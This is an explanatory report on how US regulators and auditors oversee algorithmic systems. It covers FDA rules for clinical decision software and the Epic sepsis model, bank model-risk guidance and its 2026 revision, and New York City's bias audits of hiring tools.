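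The FDA issued the current guidance on 6 January 2026, replacing a 2022 version, and reissued it with a small correction on 29 January. The main change is to the treatment of software that gives a single answer. Under the 2022 guidance, a program generally had to offer a list of options to avoid regulation as a device. Now, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the program meets the other conditions, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules. A program can therefore recommend one antibiotic after considering a patient's symptoms and history. *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026), a presentation from March 2026, contrasts two programs that predict heart attacks and similar events. The FDA does not intend to enforce the rules for one that estimates future risk from blood pressure, smoking and a few other facts. It will regulate one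 that predicts an event in the next 24 hours, because a doctor would have too little time to check the reasoning.

Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, presented the new guidance as a cut in unnecessary regulation. The law firm Covington doubts that it was a fundamental shift. Its *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) points out that the FDA has not defined "clinically appropriate" or explained how AI products in particular could meet the four conditions. The day after releasing the guidance, the FDA did take another step toward deregulation by withdrawing its guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software, as JD Supra's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* notes.

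### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and doctors need to treat it quickly. Epic Systems, which sells patient-record software to American hospitals, included a model in its product that repeatedly scored patients' risk of sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals used it, and Epic had not sought FDA clearance. The model was a kind of logistic regression, the same simple type as the veterans' score, but hospitals could not easily examine it because Epic kept the details secret.

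Epic had reported an accuracy of 0.76 to 0.83 on a standard scale. The figure is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to one without, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a check on 38,455 stays at their own hospital and measured 0.63. They also counted alerts, using a threshold within the range Epic recommended. Scaled to 1,000 hospital stays, the results were:

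| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 22 | 159 | 181 |
| No alert | 44 | 775 | 819 |
| Total | 66 | 934 | 1,000 |

The model caught a third of the cases and raised about eight alerts for each one it caught. Alerting 181 patients at random would have caught 12 cases, compared with the model's 22, so its alerts were only slightly informative. Doctors had also noticed many of those 22 on their own. The model flagged patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics in only about 5 stays per 1,000, and these were the patients an alert could most obviously have helped.

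Epic objected that hospitals are supposed to tune the model before using it, but tuning the alert threshold can't raise the 0.63 because that figure doesn't depend on a threshold. In 2022 the health news site STAT reported that Epic had overhauled the model. Epic now advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it. The company had also adopted a more widely accepted definition of sepsis and made the model depend less on whether a doctor had already ordered antibiotics.

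In 2024 Fahad Kamran and colleagues, also at Michigan, tested the older version and found that it ranked patients correctly 87% of the time when they counted scores from the whole hospital stay. The figure fell to 62% when they used only scores from before a patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53% when they used only scores from before a doctor had ordered a blood culture. The model had apparently been picking up doctors' suspicions from their orders, so an evaluation that ignored timing would have overstated how well it could warn them.

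The FDA has since made clear that it considers such software a device. When the FDA published its earlier guidance in September 2022, STAT's headline said that AI tools warning of sepsis should be regulated as devices. Discoveries in Health Policy's *FDA Releases Final Guidance on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2022) reproduced that headline. The 2026 guidance keeps sepsis alarms on the list of devices. The Michigan researchers exposed the failure without examining the model's internal workings. They needed the model's scores, the patients' outcomes and the freedom to publish, and any large hospital using the model had the scores and outcomes.

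### What recalls can and cannot show

Researchers have used recall records to look for failures in devices that the FDA has authorised. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 cleared AI devices with the FDA's recall database in November 2024. Sixty devices (6.3%) had been recalled, some more than once. Of the 182 recalls, 109 concerned errors in diagnosis or measurement. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for 510(k) devices in general. After adjustment for company type, medical specialty and period of clearance, devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7).

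Windecker and colleagues counted 43 recalled devices among their 903. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, went back to the same 903 and asked how long each device had lasted before a recall and what predicted it. Their raw counts look like strong support for demanding clinical studies, until one compares them with the counts for hardware:

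| Devices | Number | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical study reported | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| No clinical study | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| Not stated | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |
| Software only | 664 | 14 (2.1%) |
| Software with hardware | 239 | 29 (12.1%) |

Devices without a clinical study were three times as likely to be recalled as those with one, but devices that included hardware were nearly six times as likely to be recalled as pure software. Ren and colleagues used a statistical model that accounted for both factors and many others. For a typical radiology device combining software and hardware, with no earlier safety reports, they estimated the chance of a recall within a year at 3.7% with a clinical study and 4.9% without one. The uncertainty ranges, roughly 1% to 13% and 2% to 17%, overlap almost completely. Their method pulls weak effects towards zero, which may partly explain why this difference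 is much smaller than threefold. Still, Lee and colleagues did not adjust for hardware, so some of the larger effect they found may come from faulty machines rather than untested algorithms. The link between missing studies and recalls is plausible, but its size is very uncertain.

Recall data have deeper limits. A recall starts only when someone notices a fault and traces it to the device. *AEGIS*, a proposal for governing medical AI after sale, points out that a gradual loss of accuracy isn't a reportable event, so the FDA's database of adverse events can't capture it. A recall also doesn't necessarily mean that anyone was harmed or that the product left the market, since many recalls are corrections. A company that watches its products closely may recall more of them than a careless one. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices that Lee and colleagues studied but accounted for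 92% of the recalls. The researchers suggest that rushed launches could explain this, but so could wider sales or better record-keeping. If a company fixes its model in an update without calling it a recall, the fix isn't counted. The count would also have missed Epic's sepsis model, because it wasn't among the authorised devices.

Abulibdeh and colleagues looked for evidence of benefit instead. For the 1,357 AI devices authorised by 5 December 2025, they ran an automated search of the medical literature for studies of patient outcomes and collected trial registrations from the FDA's summaries. They could link 34 devices (2.5%) to a registered trial and 12 to a published one. Only 3 of the trials had a main outcome that matters directly to patients, such as death, serious illness or the ability to live independently. Most of the others measured diagnostic accuracy.

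The true number is probably higher than 3, because the search would miss a trial that neither the FDA's summary nor the literature linked to the device by name. Windecker and colleagues found 53 devices with a prospective study in an earlier and smaller set, more than the 34 that the later search could link to a registration. It would also be unreasonable to require proof that every device extends life. A program that outlines an organ on a scan saves a radiologist some time, but its effect on survival would be too small to measure. Still, even if the search missed nine in ten outcome trials, only about 30 of the 1,357 devices would have had one. For nearly all of them, doctors have to infer the benefit to patients from accuracy on test cases, and that inference can be badly wrong, as it was with the sepsis model.

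### Checking devices after sale

Like other device makers, manufacturers of AI devices must report adverse events and maintain quality controls. Rules aimed at drift are still in preparation. *From Bench to Bedside* describes draft guidance, issued by the FDA in 2025, that discusses plans for detecting changes in data once a device is in use. In September of that year, the FDA asked the public how to measure the real-world performance of AI devices. The Congressional Research Service reports that Congress then ordered the FDA to say, within 90 days of the 2026 budget's passage, which new legal powers it would need for such monitoring.

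Generative AI has made oversight more pressing, because a chatbot can invent facts and give different answers to the same question. The FDA (2026) published a discussion paper in August on medical devices that use generative AI, and asked for views on monitoring, among other topics. The agency received more than 500 comments with conflicting advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

The most concrete step so far is the FDA's contract with ECRI, an American non-profit that studies the safety of medical care, to monitor how AI devices perform in practice. ECRI (2026) announced the contract on 3 December. The monitoring system does not exist yet. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reports that in November ECRI's chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, was still looking for hospitals to help design it and gave no timetable. ECRI's existing network for reporting device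 problems now accepts reports about AI and has begun to receive them. Schabacker also questioned whether a doctor's quick glance at an AI-read X-ray protects patients, and urged hospitals to decide, before buying a tool, who has the authority to switch it off.

### Too lax or too slow

Critics who find the FDA too lax can point to the small number of outcome trials, the chains of predicates and the unfinished rules on monitoring. Others think it holds back useful tools. Lawyers at the FDA Law Blog complained in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that the 2022 guidance seemed to demand almost impossible disclosures. *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a white paper from a surgeons' society, warns that repeated reviews could keep improvements from patients if change plans aren't well designed. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative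 AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) argues that a framework badly calibrated "in either direction" could delay access to beneficial tools.

The claim that regulation delays medical AI is supported mostly by argument, and the numbers don't suggest a general blockage. The FDA's list of AI devices grew from 903 in August 2024 to about 1,450 by June 2026, or roughly 25 a month. That count leaves out products that companies abandoned or never submitted, so it can't rule out harmful delay. The claim is most plausible for generative AI. The FDA did not appear to have authorised any generative AI device by June 2026, although in March it had granted one patient-facing application "breakthrough" status, which gives a promising product closer help from the agency. But old testing methods also fit generative AI worst, so some caution is reasonable.

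Requiring a clinical study from every device before sale would be a blunt remedy. If the FDA had refused all 218 devices that declared they had no study, it would have stopped 17 that were later recalled and 201 that weren't, or about twelve unrecalled devices for each recalled one. This ratio is only a rough guide to the tradeoff, because recalled devices are not always harmful and the others are not always safe. It would be hard to justify for low-stakes software but could be acceptable for a device that decides who gets urgent treatment.

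Lee and colleagues suggest a less drastic option, clearances that expire unless the manufacturer produces confirming data. Patients would get a promising device early, and a device that failed in practice would not stay on sale by default. The Paragon Institute, a think tank, proposes in *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* (2025) to concentrate extra monitoring on devices whose outputs are unpredictable and whose mistakes could seriously hurt patients. The FDA could combine the two ideas by setting expiry dates on clearances for devices in that group and leaving the rest to the ordinary safety rules. Unpredictability is a better test than opacity here, since a complex model with fixed parameters can behave very consistently.

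Both ideas depend on data that manufacturers often lack. A company that sells a sepsis alarm knows what its software predicted, but the records of which patients fell ill and when doctors acted are at the hospital. Hospitals would need money and staff to do what Wong's team did, and a small rural hospital is less likely than the University of Michigan to have them.

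## How US regulators oversee the models banks use

A bank, unlike the maker of a sepsis alarm, can check its own credit model because it has both the model's predictions and a record of who repaid. American regulators therefore leave most of the testing to the banks. Staff inside each bank check its models, and government examiners check whether those staff do the job properly. In 2011, regulators issued guidance on how this should work. In April 2026, they replaced it with a shorter, looser version that leaves out generative AI.

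Three agencies oversee the models US banks use. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks. The Federal Reserve supervises bank holding companies and the state-chartered banks that have joined its system, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) supervises most other state-chartered banks. Examiners can demand documents that a bank would never publish, so they can see far more than the researchers who exposed the sepsis model. But their reports are confidential, so the public can't tell how many bad models they have stopped.

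### The 2011 guidance

The Federal Reserve and OCC issued their *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which bankers know by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7, in 2011. It followed a financial crisis in which banks had relied on models that underestimated how strongly losses would move together, according to American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*. The regulators warned that a model may contain errors, or that a bank may use a sound model for a job it doesn't suit. A hospital would have made the second mistake if it had sent asthmatic patients home because of the pneumonia prediction.

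Under the guidance, a bank keeps an inventory of every model it uses, is developing or has recently retired. Each entry records the model's purpose, its inputs, any limits on its use, who is responsible for it and when staff last validated it. Validation has three parts:

1. **Conceptual soundness.** Staff examine the model's design, assumptions and data, and compare it with alternatives. They also change the inputs slightly, since a large jump in the output suggests an unstable model.
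2. **Ongoing monitoring.** Staff check the data feeds and the code, compare the outputs with those of another model, and track how often employees override the model. If overrides are frequent, or usually improve the result, the model probably needs revision.
3. **Outcomes analysis.** Staff compare the model's forecasts with what happened, including in periods that its builders did not use.

Opacity mostly makes it harder to check whether a model is conceptually sound. A validator can ask whether a missed payment should lower an applicant's score by ten points on a scorecard, but a model made of thousands of branching rules has no single weight to question. The regulators had already dealt with a similar problem in models that banks buy. They wrote that if a supplier keeps its code secret, the bank may have to rely more on changing the inputs to see how the output responds, comparing the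 model with others, and studying its own results. A bank can do the same with a model that is too complex to follow. The regulators said that risk rises with complexity, but they called for more checking rather than a ban.

### Effective challenge

The central idea of the 2011 guidance from the Federal Reserve and OCC is "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by objective, informed people who can find a model's limits and get it changed. It depends on incentives, competence and influence. Validators should be people who did not build the model and have no stake in its approval. They need to understand both the mathematics and the business, and they need the authority to restrict a model's use. The regulators cared more about results than reporting lines, and suggested looking for cases in which a bank had changed a model because of its validators' work.

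This is still a first-party audit, because the bank employs the people who check its models. JPMorgan Chase had such reviewers in 2012, when traders in its investment office lost about $6.2 billion on credit derivatives. That January the bank had approved a new model of the office's "value at risk", an estimate of how much it could lose on all but its worst days. The new model roughly halved the reported figure. The bank's inquiry later found that staff ran the model in spreadsheets and copied data in by hand. One formula divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, which made the market look about half as volatile as it was.

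Every formula in those spreadsheets was readable, so the reviewers could have found the error without any explanation method. They had asked for only limited back-testing (comparing past forecasts with outcomes), while the trading office pressed for quick approval. The guidance was nine months old at the time. The case shows how a bank can have reviewers without effective challenge. It doesn't show that the guidance was useless, since nobody counts the losses that good validation prevents.

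### When defaults exceed the forecast

Suppose a bank's model predicts that 2% of 10,000 borrowers, or 200, will default within a year, and 260 do. If defaults were independent, their number would vary around 200 with a standard deviation of √(10,000 × 0.02 × 0.98) = 14, so the excess of 60 is 4.3 standard deviations. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than once in 10,000 years, so the validator would conclude that the model underestimates risk.

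But borrowers live in the same economy, so a recession or a factory closure can make many of them default together. Suppose the true default rate is 1.5% in good years and 2.5% in bad ones, and that good and bad years are equally common. The model's 2% is then correct on average, but in a bad year the bank should expect 250 defaults, and 260 would be unremarkable.

More generally, if every pair of borrowers has the same correlation ρ between their defaults, the standard deviation becomes √(196 × (1 + 9,999ρ)):

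| Correlation between defaults | Standard deviation | Excess of 60, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | 4.3 |
| 0.001 | 46 | 1.3 |
| 0.01 | 141 | 0.4 |

Even a correlation of 0.001 matters, because 10,000 borrowers form about 50 million pairs. Lending to more people hardly helps validators test the forecast, because all the loans in a given year are exposed to the same economy. A bank with 100,000 loans and 2,600 defaults would be nearly 14 standard deviations above its forecast if defaults were independent, but only 1.3 above it at a correlation of 0.001. Validators therefore need several years of results, preferably including a bad year.

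The opposite mistake is to blame the economy for every bad forecast, in which case no model would ever fail. Under the 2011 guidance, validators had to work out whether a gap came from a missing factor, another error in the model's design or chance. For the 260 defaults, they might proceed like this:

1. They confirm that the bank counted defaults in the same way as the model's builders did, and that the input data were correct.
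2. They compare the result with credit bureau data on similar borrowers elsewhere. If defaults rose by 30% at other lenders too, the economy is a likely cause.
3. They divide the loans by region, product and source. Suppose 2,000 of them came through a new broker. The model predicted 40 defaults in that group and 100 occurred, while the other 8,000 loans produced exactly the predicted 160. A recession would probably have hit both groups, so the validators would look into the broker, who may have overstated applicants' incomes.
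4. They check whether the borrowers the model rated as riskier still default more often. If so, adjusting the overall level may be enough. If not, the bank probably needs a new model.

While a model is being revised, the bank can limit its use or hold extra capital against losses. Before switching to the revised version, the bank tests the old and new models against the same outcomes. Validators can run these tests on an opaque model if they have its predictions and the bank's records, but they learn much less about applicants the bank refused.

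### The April 2026 revision

On 17 April 2026 the three agencies withdrew the 2011 guidance. The Federal Reserve numbers the replacement SR 26-2, and the OCC issued it as Bulletin 2026-13. The Federal Reserve's new *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* keeps the inventory, the three parts of validation and effective challenge, but mostly as descriptions of good practice. Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the two texts, covers most of these differences:

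| | 2011 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Methods covered | Any quantitative method that turns data into estimates | Complex methods only, without simple arithmetic or most rule-based software |
| Banks covered | No size threshold at first; the FDIC set one of $1 billion in assets in 2017 | Mainly those with over $30 billion in assets |
| Regular review | At least once a year | No fixed interval |
| Independence of validators | Detailed advice on reporting lines, pay and authority | Enough independence to stay objective |
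| Models from suppliers | Evidence from the supplier, validation by the bank and a contingency plan | An understanding of the model and monitoring of its results |
| Generative and agentic AI | No mention | Out of scope |
| Failure to comply | Consequences unclear | No supervisory criticism |

Supervisory criticism is a formal notice from examiners that a bank must fix something. The agencies' promise not to issue it is a smaller change than it looks because they had already adopted general statements about the limited role of guidance, as Sullivan & Cromwell notes. They can also still act if a bank breaks the law or manages its models so badly that the practice is "unsafe or unsound". But an examiner who finds that a bank skipped a validation now has to show why this was dangerous. That will prevent some pointless criticism, but it also makes examiners more likely to act on a weak model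 only after it has lost money.

The revision also accommodates opaque models better than the old text did. If validators cannot usefully assess the theory behind a model, they may use measures of interpretability or compare it with other models. This applies to even the most complex machine learning systems that score loan applicants, unless they are generative or agentic.

The main argument for loosening the guidance is cost. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), another law firm's analysis, reports that banks had invested heavily in validation cycles, documentation and staff structures, and that examiners had applied the guidance more rigidly than intended, especially at small community banks. The old definition of a model was broad enough to include some spreadsheets. According to American Banker, the Government Accountability Office, which audits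 federal agencies for Congress, had concluded that the 2011 guidance was legally a rule. Rob Nichols, head of the American Bankers Association, said in ABA Banking Journal's *Banking agencies issue revised risk management model guidance* (2026) that the old framework had created uncertainty over AI and made it harder for banks to innovate.

Neither Orrick nor Nichols put a figure on the cost. The complaint is most convincing for small banks, but the 2011 text already allowed them to do much less, and the annual review could just confirm earlier work. Much of the excess therefore came from how people applied the guidance. The OCC had begun to correct this before the revision. FindKnowDo's *OCC Updates Exam Policies to Reduce Burdens for Community Banks* describes a bulletin confirming that community banks need not validate their models every year. The burden on a small lender with a few models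 is a weak reason to drop the annual review at a bank with hundreds.

### Generative and agentic AI

Generative systems produce text, images or code, and agentic systems carry out tasks on their own, such as making payments. The agencies left both out of the new guidance because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". In the same footnote, they wrote that a bank's general risk management should determine the controls on any tool the guidance doesn't cover. Banks are therefore still expected to manage these systems, but they can decide how.

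Outcomes analysis compares a forecast with a result, but a chatbot that answers a customer's question makes no forecast. This is a good technical reason not to apply the old tests unchanged. The 2011 definition of a model also required a quantitative output, so banks could reasonably wonder whether it covered chatbots. The tests do fit some generative systems, such as one that flags suspicious payments, because staff can count how many flags were right.

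American Banker's opinion piece accepts that rigid use of the old guidance was slowing down sensible projects, but objects that regulators removed a framework without replacing it. Banks were left with advice that is less specific for the models they understand less well. Agents make this gap more serious because they can pass work to one another, so one agent's error becomes the next one's input. A validator who checks each agent separately may miss how the error spreads.

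By June, examiners had begun asking about AI in routine examinations, according to a Reuters report cited in PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). Tolomia (2026), in *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus*, reports that examiners asked how banks govern AI, what risks suppliers bring and whether anyone can shut a system off. State agencies, which supervise about 79% of US banks, received their own questions and risk tiers from their umbrella group in September, as Pape (2026) describes in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*.

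In November the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a framework aimed mainly at generative and agentic systems. Following a recent executive order, it uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so the term doesn't imply that banks have machines cleverer than people. Examiners may look at a system's purpose, testing, human oversight and security, and at how the bank would recover from a failure. The OCC suggests that controls become stricter as the possible consequences grow, however sophisticated the system is. For example, a simple program authorized to start payments could be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

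*OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes a framework that treats explainability as one factor in a system's risk, alongside others such as whether the bank can reverse a decision and how much the system does unsupervised. This is a sensible way to treat opacity, but the framework creates no new expectations for banks and guides only the OCC's examiners.

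More specific guidance may follow. In April, the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced that the agencies would "in the near future" ask the public about model risk in general and about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems. It is unclear whether they have published that request. They published a similar one in 2021, the CFPB's *Request for Information and Comment on Financial Institutions' Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which asked how institutions govern and control AI and what they find difficult about it.

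Harker (2026) argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners already have the tools to make sure AI systems operate safely. But Pape (2026) reports in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* that state attorneys general have urged Congress to move in the opposite direction from the federal agencies. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee wants the agencies to scrap recent policies that make it harder to issue and escalate criticism of banks. These limits seem a bigger problem than the missing guidance, because examiners can ask good questions without detailed guidance but achieve little if banks can safely ignore their findings.

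### Reasons for refused borrowers

Model guidance mainly protects banks. The 2026 text defines model risk as the potential for "adverse financial consequences", and a bank that refuses a reliable borrower loses only the profit on one loan. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, separately protect refused applicants. A lender must normally notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses, it must give specific reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. It can't just say that the applicant scored too low or fell short of an internal standard. The reasons must be the ones the lender actually based its decision on, but it need not explain how each one affected the result.

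A lender using a scorecard can find the reasons for a refusal by subtracting the applicant's points from an average. Suppose a refused applicant gets 20 points for payment record and 15 for income. Applicants who only just pass average 35 on each, so the refused applicant is 15 points behind on payment record and 20 behind on income, which makes income the main reason. But if the lender compares the applicant with all applicants, who average 40 for payment record and 30 for income, the gaps are 20 and 15, and payment record is the main reason. The official commentary on Regulation B accepts both comparisons, so even a fully readable model can give two defensible answers.

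An opaque model has no points to subtract, so lenders often use an explanation method such as SHAP. They compare the applicant with a reference group, estimate how much each fact lowered the score, and translate the facts that lowered it most into phrases such as "too much debt for your income". The estimates again depend on the choice of reference group, and they may not accurately reflect how the model works. Some lenders also build in constraints, for example so that an extra missed payment can never raise a score. This prevents some absurd reasons but still lets the model combine facts in complicated ways.

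The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes Regulation B, said in a 2022 circular that using a complex model does not excuse a lender from giving specific reasons for refusing credit. In 2023 it added that lenders may not tick the closest item on a sample form if that item isn't the real reason. The circulars only interpret this duty, so withdrawing them would not end it. The April revision did not end it either, although the OCC also withdrew its 1997 guidance on credit-scoring models that day. Morrison Foerster notes that under the OCC's November framework, using AI does not change a bank's legal obligations, even if opacity makes an outcome harder to explain. The guidance on validation would not cover a bank's use of a language model to refuse loans, but the bank would still have to give every refused applicant the real reasons.

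## New York City's bias audits of hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that screen job applicants with software to hire an outside auditor every year to compare how the software treats people of different sexes and races, and to publish a summary of the results. It does not require them to give rejected applicants specific reasons, as American lenders must do for refused borrowers. The audit covers only outcomes, so an auditor can do it with a table of how many people in each group applied and how many got through, without examining the model. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) describes the city as the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms.

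### What the law requires

The City Council passed the law in 2021. After two rounds of public comment and two postponements, the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing it on 5 July 2023. It applies to employers and employment agencies filling jobs in the city, including remote jobs that report to an office there. It covers tools that use machine learning or similar methods to turn information about a candidate into a score, label or ranking, but only if the employer does one of three things:

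- It relies on the tool's output alone.
- It gives the output more weight than any other criterion.
- It uses the output to overrule a conclusion based on other evidence, such as a recruiter's opinion.

Two employers can therefore rent the same CV-ranking program and have different duties. An employer that interviews the 50 highest-ranked people needs an audit, but one that treats the ranking as one of four equal factors does not. Each employer decides for itself which case applies to it.

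According to the law firm DLA Piper's briefing *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), employers that use a covered tool must have an independent auditor check it every year, post a summary of the latest results on their website, and notify candidates. The city's rules disqualify auditors who helped build, distribute or use the tool, who work for the employer or the vendor, or who have a financial interest in either. The employer still chooses and pays the auditor, so some people would not call this a third-party audit.

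The notice must tell candidates that the employer will use an automated tool and which qualifications and characteristics it assesses. DLA Piper describes a right to opt out by requesting a different selection process, but Wright and colleagues point out that employers do not have to provide one unless another law requires it, for instance because of a disability. Most people who object to the tool can therefore be sure of avoiding it only by not applying.

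Local Law 144 sets no pass mark for bias audits. An employer whose tool advances white applicants at twice the rate of Black applicants complies as long as it publishes that fact and notifies candidates. Other laws forbid discrimination, but DCWP does not enforce them. It can impose penalties of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day for breaches of Local Law 144. The law doesn't specify whether a violation means a tool, a job advertisement or an applicant, so it is unclear how large a fine could get.

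### Selection rates, impact ratios and the four-fifths rule

A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants that the tool advances. Its impact ratio is that rate divided by the highest rate of any group. If 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 men and 40 women advance, the selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4. The impact ratio is 0.5 ÷ 0.5 = 1 for men and 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8 for women. Auditors calculate these figures for each sex, each racial or ethnic category and each combination of the two, such as Asian women.

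Federal guidelines from 1978 treat a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.8, as evidence that a hiring procedure may be harming a group. The women's ratio in the example just meets this four-fifths rule. The rule is a rough guide, and a ratio above or below 0.8 doesn't settle whether an employer has broken the law.

The rule ignores sample size. If a tool treated both sexes alike and advanced 45% of everyone, the number advanced out of 100 men would differ from the number out of 100 women by ten or more about one time in six, just by chance. If 5,000 of 10,000 men and 4,000 of 10,000 women advanced, the ratio would again be 0.8, but chance would not plausibly explain the gap.

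Many tools give scores and leave the employer to choose a cut-off. For these, the law replaces the selection rate with a scoring rate, the share of a group that scores above the median of all applicants. This measure can miss differences at the employer's cut-off. Suppose 500 men and 500 women take a test, and 250 of each score above the median. The published audit would show an impact ratio of 1. But if the employer interviews only the 50 highest scorers, and 35 of them are men, then 7% of men and 3% of women get an interview, a ratio of 0.43.

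### What the published audits contain

The city keeps no public collection of audits, so Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, had to find them one by one. The team, from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and several universities, spent hundreds of hours searching, starting when the law took effect. They looked through employers' careers pages and privacy policies, searched for common phrases, and checked auditors' websites. Some employers had replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address, and one report disappeared before the team could verify its data.

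By early November 2024, the researchers had 44 reports containing 116 audits, each of one tool for one type of job. They found audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although an industry report found that more than 98% of those companies use applicant tracking software. Some of that software may not be covered by the law, so the gap doesn't measure lawbreaking. The researchers could find 2024 successors for only 13 of the 25 reports dated 2023.

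In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. All of these low ratios came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together, rather than by sex alone. This does not show that half the tools discriminate, because an audit of all 14 combinations of sex and race has 14 chances to produce a low ratio. If each ratio independently had a 5% chance of falling below 0.8 by luck, about half of all audits of perfectly fair tools would include at least one. The rule applies the same threshold regardless of sample size, so small groups are more likely to fall below it by chance.

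An audit with no low ratios is not strong evidence of fairness either, because the result depends on the data the auditor used. Three-quarters of the reports used records of real applicants, and 16% used test data, which the law allows when there are too few real records. The team could not identify the source for the rest. One auditor had produced applicants' scores with a random-number function, and another used test data that gave every group exactly the same selection rate, so neither audit measured how the tool treats real people.

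Auditors who use real records may combine records from several employers that use the same tool. Suppose one employer's tool advances 250 of 500 men and 150 of 500 women, a ratio of 0.6. Nine other employers, with the same number of male and female applicants, use different settings and advance half the men and half the women. The combined ratio is 0.96, and all ten employers can post it. Gerchick and colleagues often could not tell how much of an employer's own data was in the audit on its website. Reports on tools from the vendor HireVue, posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington, appeared to share some identical results. Pooling could be an innocent explanation, but it was not clear from the reports whether the data had been pooled.

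The law also lets auditors leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data. This avoids meaningless ratios based on a handful of people, but it mostly removes Native Hawaiians, Pacific Islanders, American Indians and Alaska Natives. In 54% of audits, at least one ratio was above 1, which should be impossible if the auditor divides by the highest rate. Some auditors had chosen a different comparison group. In 86% of audits, the team could not find the date the employer first used the tool, which the law requires employers to disclose.

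### Applicants of unknown sex or race

Applicants often decline to state their sex or race. Some of this information was missing in 83% of the audits, and several audits lacked it for well over half of applicants. Auditors must report how many applicants have missing information but leave them out of the ratios.

This can change the result a great deal. In the example of 100 men and 100 women, suppose another 40 people applied without giving their sex, and 10 of them advanced. The published ratio would still be 0.8, but the true one would depend on who they were:

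| The 40 other applicants | Men advancing | Women advancing | Women's rate ÷ men's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out of the calculation | 50 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.80 |
| All women | 50 of 100 | 50 of 140 | 0.71 |
| All men | 60 of 140 | 40 of 100 | 0.93 |
| 20 of each, 5 of each advancing | 55 of 120 | 45 of 120 | 0.82 |
| 10 men who advanced, 30 women who did not | 60 of 110 | 40 of 130 | 0.56 |
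| 10 women who advanced, 30 men who did not | 50 of 130 | 50 of 110 | 1.18 |

If all 40 were women, the ratio would fall to 0.71, below four-fifths. If the 10 who advanced were women and the rest were men, the tool would instead favour women.

Gerchick and colleagues applied similar reasoning to the real audits. The law doesn't require auditors to report how many of the unknown applicants advanced, so the team assumed that all of these applicants belonged to whichever group it was examining, and calculated the group's selection rate if none or all of them had advanced. In the example, the women's selection rate would be between 40 ÷ 140 = 0.29 and 80 ÷ 140 = 0.57. Dividing by the men's rate of 0.5 gives ratios between 0.57 and 1.14.

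By this method, 70% of the published ratios the team could test might be below 0.8. The researchers acknowledge that the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. If they had the same mix of groups as the known applicants, the share would be 28%. Both percentages count ratios that could be below 0.8, so they don't estimate how many tools discriminate. The team recommends that auditors publish how many of the missing applicants advanced, which could narrow the range of possible ratios. In the example, knowing that 10 of the 40 advanced raises the lowest possible ratio from 0.57 to 0.71 if all 40 are women.

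### Why a missing audit doesn't prove a breach

Wright and colleagues tried to find out how many employers were complying. In October and November 2023, they had 155 Cornell University students act as job seekers and search for the audits and notices of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The researchers then checked the findings and emailed the employers. In total, they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers with jobs open in New York at the time, 14 had posted an audit.

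About 95% of the employers studied had no posted audit, but this does not show that they were breaking the law. An employer without a posted audit may not use hiring software at all, or may have correctly decided that its tool plays too small a part in hiring to be covered. It may also have misread the law, never heard of it, failed to find an auditor, or commissioned an audit and hidden the result. Because outsiders can't tell these cases apart, they can confirm that some employers comply but can't establish that any particular one does not. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

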